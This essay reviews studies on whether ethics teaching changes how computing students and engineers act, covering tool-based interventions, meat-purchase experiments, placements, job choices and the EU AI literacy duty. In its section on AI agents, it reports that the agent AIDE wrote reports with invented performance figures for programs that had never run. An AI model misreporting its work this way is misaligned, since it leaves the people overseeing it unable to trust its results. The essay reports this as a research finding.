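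McNamara and colleagues suggest that famous cases may influence developers where a list of principles does not. Teachers could reasonably try this, but the researchers did not control which participants knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and a participant who recognises the story can also tell which answer looks bad. In a better test, researchers would randomly choose which students hear about Volkswagen, then give everyone a problem from another industry.

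### Help that arrives during the work

Engineers read a code of ethics or hear a lecture before they face a particular problem. Other researchers have tried giving people information while they work on the data.

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud as they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Some of them had a *datasheet*, a document that describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Those engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one.

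Boyd divides ethical sensitivity into recognising an issue, working out its particulars and judging what to do. Engineers with a datasheet relied on it heavily to work out the particulars. An engineer might feel uneasy about a collection of faces and then look up whether the people in the photographs had agreed to their use. A think-aloud study is a better guide to engineers' behaviour than a questionnaire because the engineers have to find the problem themselves. But Boyd measured what they noticed and understood, not whether the finished face-recognition system treated people better.

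Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) did examine finished models in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*. Their add-on for the JupyterLab programming environment, Retrograde, tracks how a data scientist changes the data and displays warnings at relevant moments. If someone is about to discard every row with a missing value, for example, Retrograde can show whether those values are missing more often for one demographic group.

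In the experiment, 51 data scientists built a model to approve or reject loan applications. One group got warnings from Retrograde throughout, another got them only at the end, and the third worked without it. People who saw warnings throughout were much less likely than those without the tool to use race or other protected characteristics as predictors. They were more likely to estimate missing values than to throw away whole rows, and as a group they produced models whose performance differed less between racial groups. They were also less comfortable with the idea of deploying their models. None of the participants without Retrograde calculated the key information themselves.

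This is better evidence than a rise in stated intentions, because the warnings changed the models. But the groups averaged only 17 people, and a model that leaves out race can still discriminate through related information such as a postcode. Participants also had help at each step, whereas a course has to prepare students to notice problems without warnings. An employer that controls its engineers' tools might reasonably install the warnings first and decide about the course later.

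*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a moral prompt with a technical tool. Twelve data scientists built models to predict loan risk and income. The prompt was a short story, such as an account of discrimination in lending, at the top of the programming notebook. The tool was Aequitas, which measures a model's fairness. Both increased responsible behaviour and made the models fairer without making them less accurate. Aequitas improved fairness more but took more mental effort, while the story increased motivation more.

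The story seems to have worked where Cowgill's reminder did not, possibly because it described a specific injustice in the same kind of decision the participants were about to automate. Twelve people are too few to be sure, particularly against an experiment with about 400, but a teacher could easily test whether a specific story works better than a general warning.

### When an AI agent builds the model

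Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested how much an engineer who relies on AI agents can achieve by telling them to be fair. They asked two agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a program that identifies cancerous skin lesions in photographs. The instructions came in four versions:

- The first described the task and did not mention fairness.
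- The second added "Be fair towards skin tone."
- The third also told the agent to minimise the gap in performance between light and dark skin.
- The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

Each agent ran seven times with each version of the instructions. None of AIDE's programs measured fairness or examined the skin-tone column with the first two versions. Three of the seven measured fairness and tried to improve it with the third version, and all seven did with the fourth. Yet the more detailed instructions did not make the results fairer. For patients with the darkest skin, AIDE's programs often distinguished cancer from harmless lesions little better than guessing would, and reweighting the examples could not fix that. A program written by human experts and trained on a cleaned version of the data was much fairer.

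The pattern is close to what Cowgill found with people. A general appeal did little, specific advice often went unused, and cleaner data seems to have mattered more than either. Both agents ran on OpenAI models that are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The experiment still shows a problem with evaluating a course by reading students' code. An assessor who checked for fairness measures would have given full marks to all seven of AIDE's best-instructed programs. AIDE also produced some reports with invented performance figures for programs that had never run, so assessors have to run each program themselves.

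*Ethics by Configuration* examined 40,079 files of standing instructions for AI agents, from 8,893 software projects, and found ethics-related instructions in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Some of the instructions counted may simply be good engineering practice. Most concerned the developers themselves, such as rules that a person must approve the agent's actions. They concerned users of the finished software less often, and society rarely. Researchers could conveniently look for the effects of a course in these files, but nobody has yet tested whether agents obey the instructions, so for now the files are evidence of what developers wanted, much as survey answers would be.

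AI assistants further complicate these tests. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found in experiments that the age and gender of the person giving the instructions can substantially change the design, content and code of AI-generated websites. Two students who learned the same lesson and gave an AI assistant the same request might therefore submit different software.

### Designing a sound test

These experiments tested data, texts, documents and tools. None examined what students built after taking an ethics course. A university could do that with an existing module.

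As in the staggered survey, a computer randomly assigns half the students to take the ethics module first. The others spend the same amount of time on an unrelated topic, such as software testing, and take the module after the study. The analysis should count every student in the group they were assigned to, even those who skipped the class. Dropping them would leave the keenest students in the taught group and repeat the problem with Cowgill's guide.

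The researcher then waits until the following term and uses a project in a different course, which should cover a different topic from the module. If the module was about hiring, students might build a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that a clinic can book two people into the same slot. Patients who depend on an unreliable bus service have missed more appointments in the past. The program may therefore double-book them more often, and those who do arrive on time will wait longer. The students' brief is to build a useful program, with no mention of fairness.

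The main measure could be how often each program wrongly predicts a missed appointment for patients with and without a car, when tested on records the students have never seen. The researcher should preregister this measure, since a project like this offers dozens of possible comparisons. The researcher should also report accuracy, since a program that flags nobody would treat both groups equally but be useless to the clinic.

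Software can calculate these figures, but people have to judge the rest, such as whether a student warned the clinic about the program's weaknesses. The assessors must not know who took the module. Removing names isn't enough, because terms like "stakeholders" and "value tensions" in a student's report can reveal that the student took it. Assessors can reduce this problem by scoring the program's behaviour before they open the written report. Two people should score each project independently, so the researcher can check how far they agree.

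Students in both groups should use the same version of the same AI assistant, and the researcher should save the instructions they give it. If the taught group's programs turn out fairer, the researcher may be able to tell from those records whether students asked for a fairness check, rejected a bad first attempt or had better luck. The researcher also has to limit copying between the groups, as Cowgill and colleagues did when they designed their homework experiment.

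A second project could test whether students give anything up for fairness. For example, part of the grade could depend on accuracy, and the fairest program might be slightly less accurate than the best one. The first project cannot test this if the fairer program is also the more accurate one.

### How many students it takes

The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations, each group needs about this many people:

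**n ≈ 16 / *d*²**

Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires 64 students per group, an effect of 0.3 about 180, and an effect of 0.2 about 400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of students needed. Rearranging the same formula gives the smallest effect that each earlier study had a good chance of detecting, if its groups were roughly equal in size.

| Study | What the researchers examined | People per group | Smallest effect |
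|---|---|---|---|
| Román Almánzar and colleagues | Stated intentions | About 130 | 0.35 |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Programs' predictions | About 100 | 0.40 |
| McNamara and colleagues, professionals | Choices in imagined situations | About 50 | 0.55 |
| McNamara and colleagues, students | Choices in imagined situations | About 30 | 0.7 |
| Harrison and colleagues | Code and loan models | 17 | 0.97 |

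A researcher should plan for a small effect. The Toronto modules raised attitude scores by about 0.6 standard deviations within the same term, and the effect on a project months later is likely to be smaller, because students forget what they learned and the project depends on many other skills. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the study needs 360 students in total, or 450 if a fifth of those enrolled fail to submit a usable project.

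Randomising whole classes is easier to organise than randomising individual students, but it requires many more students because classmates share a lecturer and influence one another. If each class has 30 students and differences between classes account for 5% of the variation in project scores, the number of students required per group rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, from 180 to about 440.

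Adjusting for marks from an earlier project can reduce the number of students needed. If those marks correlate at 0.6 with scores on the later project, the adjustment removes 36% of the unexplained variation, and about 115 students per group will be enough. The assessors' workload is also manageable, since reading 360 reports twice takes 120 hours at ten minutes per reading. A large programme like Toronto's could run such a trial alone, and smaller departments could share one project and pool their students, as long as each department randomises its own.

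## Following graduates into jobs and workplaces

Researchers have rarely followed students into their first jobs, where the pressures differ from those of a project in a later course. A student decides how to build a course project, and the person who marks it may well approve of fairness checks, while a graduate has a manager, a deadline, rent to pay and colleagues who never took the ethics module. The best evidence that an ethics class can change conduct at all comes from philosophy students' lunch purchases.

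### Meat purchases after a philosophy class

The earlier evidence was discouraging. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013), a draft review, could draw on only four direct studies of conduct. Two tested honesty in a laboratory and two recorded donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, though Schwitzgebel thought the research was too sparse to support a conclusion.

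Schwitzgebel then ran an experiment with two other philosophers, Cokelet and Singer, and published it in 2020 under the same title. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, about 28 each, from before and after the class.

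Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the control group. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported on an early version of the study in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* and wrote that meat-eating showed no sign of recovering during the two months of data.

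The team repeated the work with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). This time everyone read an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42% among the 113 students whose receipts the team obtained, and stayed level among 226 students who had not received the teaching.

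These results deserve more weight than a survey because receipts record what students bought, while surveys rely on what students report about themselves. However, the first experiment had receipts for only 37% of its students, and only for food they bought on campus, so a student who gave up burgers at lunch but ate them at home would count as a success. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out an unknown confounding variable, and that another nudge might reverse a real effect.

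It is also unclear what changed the students' minds. Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most, since a teaching assistant or classmate who mentions being vegetarian makes it look normal and achievable. He ranks the video second and rational argument last, while Cokelet and Singer think reason may have played a bigger part. The 2021 study is some evidence against the video's influence, because students who saw it were no more likely to call factory-farmed meat unethical, although it may have affected what they bought.

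If Schwitzgebel is right about social influence, a student who takes up a habit because respected people in the classroom have it could drop it in an office where nobody does. This is a problem for engineering teachers because graduates spend far longer at work than in the classroom.

It is also unusually easy to act on a moral conclusion at lunch. A student who decides against meat can order something else the same day without asking anybody, but an engineer who decides that a hiring tool needs another month of testing has to persuade people who want to sell it. The meat experiments show that an ethics class can change what students do when the choice is easy, frequent and entirely their own.

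### Toronto's students on work placements

Dougherty says the deepest claim of the embedded-ethics movement is that its graduates will reason ethically about the systems they build, but knows of no test of that claim for theory courses. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto began to test it for computer science more broadly in *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (2024).

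They asked whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, and whether students became better at recognising ethical issues during an industrial or research placement. They also asked students whether the modules had helped them deal with the issues they met. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says the Toronto team's wider research also uses a control group for internships and placements.

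The answers were encouraging. In *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics into their work*, Horton says that students benefited at work after modules in only one or two courses. Horton and colleagues write more cautiously in their abstract that the results "suggest" a positive impact and that the questions need further assessment. The university's summaries give the direction of the results but no counts, so a department can't tell from them whether the modules helped most of the interns or a handful.

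Recognising an ethical issue on a placement is closer to real conduct than rating one's own confidence in class. But if students report the issues themselves, a module could raise the number of reports just by teaching students to label more situations as ethical issues. Suppose two interns each find customers' home addresses in a test file and delete them. The intern who took a privacy module reports an ethical issue, while the other calls it tidying up and reports nothing.

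The question about whether a module helped has a different weakness, because only students who took the module can answer it. They may credit the module with something they would have done anyway.

Some of the students' accounts do describe actions. One intern added accessibility features that nobody had asked for. Another, working as a data engineer, recognised that some of the data might be personal and handled it more carefully. A third reported having "the proper language to express my concerns". Malaikah Hussain, who took a module on contact tracing in first year, organised an event during a later internship about electronic waste and the life cycle of the company's technology. The university chose these examples to promote the programme, so they don't show how common such actions are.

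The results of the meat experiments were easier to measure. Students in the 2021 study read an argument for one conclusion, so the researchers knew what to count. Toronto chose instead to teach students "how – not what – to think". That is a reasonable principle for a university, but two interns who took the same module might do opposite things with a customer's data, and a researcher would have to judge how well each of them reasoned.

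The effect may also fade without further teaching, which graduates get only if an employer provides it. According to Abdalla and colleagues' summary of Horton and colleagues' 2023 study, students' interest and confidence scores fell between terms and returned to their earlier level after another module.

Interns may need more help deciding how to respond to ethical problems than recognising them. Sainty and Trede (2026), in *Why centring the student voice in WIL matters for educators*, report on journals and focus groups with business students, recent graduates and older alumni. Many could recognise questionable practices during internships but struggled with how, when and whether to act. Business students are trained differently from programmers, but interns in both fields are new, temporary and often hoping for a job offer.

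### What job-seekers put first

Choosing an employer is often a computer science student's first big professional decision, and students make it before any employer can give them orders. Abdalla and colleagues therefore chose the job search as a test of whether students use what they learned. Most of their results come from the 90 final-year students and recent graduates among their 129 respondents in Canada and the United States.

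The survey compared respondents' stated values with their job applications. Respondents listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. They then said how they felt about their work contributing to military use, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy and harm to mental health. Those who had applied to a company linked to one of their concerns saw examples of that company's conduct and gave their reactions.

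| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work–life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |
| Other | 6.49 |

Ethics ranked last of the six named considerations, but a ranking can't show by how much. Someone who would give up a tenth of their salary to avoid weapons work could still truthfully rank pay first, because they have to cover rent before they can turn down jobs. Asking how much pay people would give up for ethical reasons would reveal more.

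About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among respondents who had a concern and had applied to a company linked to it, 55% said the information made them less likely to apply for roles there.

Abdalla and colleagues write that "only 55%" said they were less likely to apply. That figure may overstate how many would act differently, since respondents didn't have to follow through on their answers. It may also understate how seriously people took the matter. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% already had some awareness of the examples, and a student who knew about a company's military contracts before applying had no new reason to change their plans. Applying is also a weaker commitment than accepting a job. One respondent said that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would be a factor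 in whether they accepted a job.

The survey cannot show whether ethics teaching made any difference, because almost all the respondents had received some. Abdalla and colleagues checked the degree requirements at the institutions that supplied several respondents. Of these, 56% required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the others had compulsory modules. Respondents gave ethics an average rank of 5.01, but without an untaught group for comparison, we can't tell whether the teaching raised ethics from a lower priority, such as an average rank of 5.8, or left its rank unchanged.

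Most of the courses had not tried to prepare students for this decision either. Abdalla and colleagues read ethics syllabuses from the institutions with the six largest groups of respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. A class on biased data may have taught its subject well without making students better prepared to choose between job offers.

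### Reasons for applying anyway

The students' explanations are the most useful part of the survey for a teacher. Abdalla and colleagues classified the largest group of explanations, given by 18% of respondents, as *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for detaching one's actions from one's moral standards. One way to do this is to minimise the harm. For instance, a respondent asked about privacy said they had nothing to hide.

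Many others talked about money. Canadians more often described desperation, and several said they would be grateful for any computing job, while Americans more often wanted high pay or a career boost. A few respondents felt no conflict because they were proud to do military work.

The typical justification also changed with the issue.

| Concern | Common justification | A question to ask in class |
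|---|---|---|
| Military use | It depends on what my team works on | Who else at the company can use what your team builds? |
| Exploitative working conditions | I could not find a job if I ruled out every such company | Which companies have you looked at, and which are worst? |
| Privacy | The pay and the name on my CV matter more | How much less would you accept to work elsewhere? |
| Mental health | Users, lawmakers or society should deal with it | What can you change that a user cannot? |

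Some of these are good reasons. An engineer on a company's maps team contributes less to a weapon than one who designs its guidance system. A graduate with debts and no other offer may decide, after careful thought, to take the job. A teacher who treats every such answer as an excuse will alienate students who have reasoned well. Abdalla and colleagues similarly concede that students who seemed unconcerned may have cared about ethical issues the survey did not list.

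Students also commonly argued that if they refused the job, someone else would take it. This argument has some force for a routine post at a large company with thousands of applicants, where one refusal may delay the employer by a few days. It has less force for a specialist who is hard to replace, or for someone whose refusal would encourage others to refuse. It also addresses only the consequences of refusing, so it does not answer a person's belief that helping to build a surveillance system is wrong in itself.

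Respondents also thought their profession cared less than they did. While 22% were strongly concerned about privacy, only 1% thought this view best represented the field. For mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. People who believe they are alone in a concern have less reason to speak up, so a lecturer could poll the class anonymously and show students the results. But Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for an unpaid survey are often more socially engaged than average. The respondents' guesses about the rest of the field might therefore be more accurate than the comparison suggests.

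### Ethical fading

In 2004, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick proposed one explanation for why people who know better still act unethically, which they called *ethical fading*. In their account, people lose sight of the moral side of a decision, so they make unethical choices while believing that they are upholding their principles. In Abdalla and colleagues' summary, ordinary psychological processes cause this fading, and a lack of formal ethics teaching has little to do with it.

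Euphemism is one of these processes. When a team calls dropping job applicants with career gaps "cleaning", its members are less likely to discuss whether it is fair. Repetition also dulls people's reactions, and small steps hide a large change. A team might begin by dropping applicants with gaps of more than two years, then one year, then six months. If those rules remove 2%, 5% and 11% of applicants, each change looks minor compared with the last version, and the team never has to decide whether to reject one applicant in nine for having taken a break.

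Fading is a failure of moral sensitivity in Rest's sense, but it can happen to people who would spot the same problem immediately in an exam. A longer course in moral theory would not obviously help, because the engineer never gets as far as applying a theory. A team habit might help, such as comparing every new rule with the original version instead of the previous one and describing its effect on applicants. Software warnings like those in Retrograde work on the same principle, because they appear while the engineer is deleting the rows.

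### Engineers without the power to change a product

A different explanation is that engineers lack power. In a 2023 study by David Widder and colleagues, engineers saw problems with how others would use their technology but often could not fix them.

Modern software makes this common. An engineer might improve a general program for finding faces in photographs. A second company builds it into a camera system, and a third sells the cameras to a police force that uses them to watch protesters. Even if the engineer makes the program equally accurate for every skin colour, the protesters will be no better off. In separate work, Widder and Dawn Nafus found that engineers often regard such consequences as too far removed from their own job to be their concern.

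The two explanations call for different remedies. Engineers whose concerns have faded need something to make them reconsider the problem, while those who see it but cannot act need authority, allies or a different employer.

The groups are difficult to tell apart by asking, because "There was nothing I could do" is accurate from some engineers and an excuse from others who never tried. A company could find out more by letting any team delay a release for a week to investigate a possible harm. If engineers began using this power for problems they already knew about, lack of authority had been holding them back. If hardly anyone used it and outside reviewers kept finding problems in the products, fading would be the better explanation, unless the engineers feared punishment for the delay.

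Some engineers put off thinking about ethics. Abdalla and colleagues cite research by Ville Vakkuri and colleagues on AI startups, whose developers agreed that ethics mattered in theory but thought it irrelevant to early-stage development. Those developers may have more influence over the design at that stage than they ever will again, because changes are usually cheapest before anyone has bought the product.

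### Teaching people to object

Advocates of ethics teaching can reply that powerlessness is partly a matter of skill. A course can teach students how to raise a concern, find colleagues who share it, or refuse a task. Michelle Tran and Casey Fiesler (2024) similarly recommend that teachers of group projects in computing acknowledge the larger structural problems of technology work and, ideally, give students practice in communication and argument.

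In the hiring example, students could draft a message telling the manager that the filter removes 11% of the women and 4% of the men, and that keeping their records would take two days of work. These details are more useful than calling the filter discriminatory, which is likely to start an argument. A classmate then plays the manager and replies that the launch is on Friday. The student has to decide whether to accept a promise to fix the filter later, ask for the decision in writing, or take the problem to someone more senior.

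Organising partly answers the argument that if one engineer refuses, someone else will do the job. A company can replace one engineer who refuses, but it would struggle to replace all eight who understand the system. Students have already tried collective pressure by confronting companies such as Lockheed Martin and Chevron at careers fairs and in interviews, but nothing suggests that an ethics course prompted them.

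Teachers should be honest about the risks to students' careers. A student who helped Abdalla and colleagues with their research asked not to be named in the acknowledgements, fearing that being linked to a study of ethics, work and politics would damage a future career. A student with that fear will need more than a script for talking to a manager. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that universities also support students who look for work in government, non-profit organisations and public interest technology, much as loan forgiveness supports some law graduates who enter public service. They expect ethics education to achieve most when students have real alternatives.

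There is little evidence that teaching people to object makes them more likely to do so at work. Tran and Fiesler gathered students' views and did not test whether practice in argument made anyone speak up at work. Their participants generally agreed that group projects are unrealistic and that this made them less willing to consider ethics in them. A role-play with nothing at stake could have the same problem. The Toronto intern who had found the right language for a concern is a hopeful example, but the programme selected it. Abdalla and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether courses built around moral agency change what students do.

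A sensible trial would follow the students into placements, count the concerns they raised, and record whom they told and what happened next. The agency scales in Padiyath and colleagues' index can measure whether students feel more capable, but an increase on those scales would be a weaker result.

### What EU employers must now teach

Employers can reach engineers when ethics teaching matters, but they can also undo it. Computing students at the University of Colorado Boulder were hard to interest in ethics partly because they believed employers did not value it, according to interviews that Abdalla and colleagues cite. Serious training at work might change that belief, while slides that staff click through once a year would confirm it.

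Employers in the European Union also have an AI literacy duty under Article 4 of the AI Act. The law defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty began on 2 February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus relaxed it in July 2026.

| | Original duty | Duty since July 2026 |
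|---|---|---|
| What a company must do | Take measures to ensure AI literacy "to their best extent" | Take measures to support its development |
| Level staff must reach | "Sufficient" | The company need not guarantee any particular level |
| Help from public bodies | Not part of the article | The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European AI Board must adopt recommendations |

Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) gives the original wording. The new version was a compromise. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council had wanted to make AI literacy voluntary, while the Parliament wanted a more prescriptive rule. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls the result "mandatory but measured".

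*AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains what this means in practice. The duty applies to companies of any size in any sector and covers contractors as well as employees. Companies have to consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom they will use it on, but they do not need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. A company that sells hiring software would therefore have good reason to discuss rejected applicants in its training, even though the article does not mention ethics.

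The article refers to people who deal with the "operation and use" of AI systems, which fits users better than designers. But the regulator tells companies to identify who develops AI as well as who uses it. Many software engineers now do both, because they build products with the help of AI agents. A company could train them to check an agent's work without ever discussing whether the product itself is a good idea.

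### What companies offer, and whether it works

Employers can choose almost any format, from self-study to workshops and advanced courses. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends training in stages. Everyone first learns the basics of data and AI and the general risks, possibly through role-play. Staff then learn about the systems their company uses, and finally take training for their role, which may focus on technical, legal or ethical questions. Ethics is therefore optional in the role-specific training, where an engineer would have time to study it properly.

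Small companies can get much of this free. German firms can call on about 100 AI instructors in a publicly supported network, and AI Campus and the appliedAI Institute offer online courses. According to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*, the Commission also keeps a repository of organisations' AI literacy practices, collected through two surveys. Employers can look there for ideas, but a practice's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

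The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, its guidance on the original duty, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. Published evaluations of employers' AI ethics training are scarce, so it is harder to say what would be effective. The German regulator recommends evaluating the training regularly and recording its type, content, length and participants. It also warns that poor AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, so those records would help a company defend itself if its AI caused harm, but they would not show whether anyone worked differently after the training.

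Yet employers are better placed than universities to find out, because they already have the code, the test results and the minutes of design reviews. A company with 40 product teams could train 20 of them, chosen at random, in spring and the rest in autumn. Before the autumn training, it could compare the concerns each group raised and the changes that followed. Reviewers who don't know which teams were trained should also test the products, since a team that prevents a problem early may never record a concern.

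The comparison should count the concerns engineers raise separately from the changes managers make. Suppose the trained teams raised 30 concerns over the summer and the other teams raised 12, but managers made three changes in each group. The training would have taught engineers to speak up but made no difference to the products, so the company's next course should be for managers.
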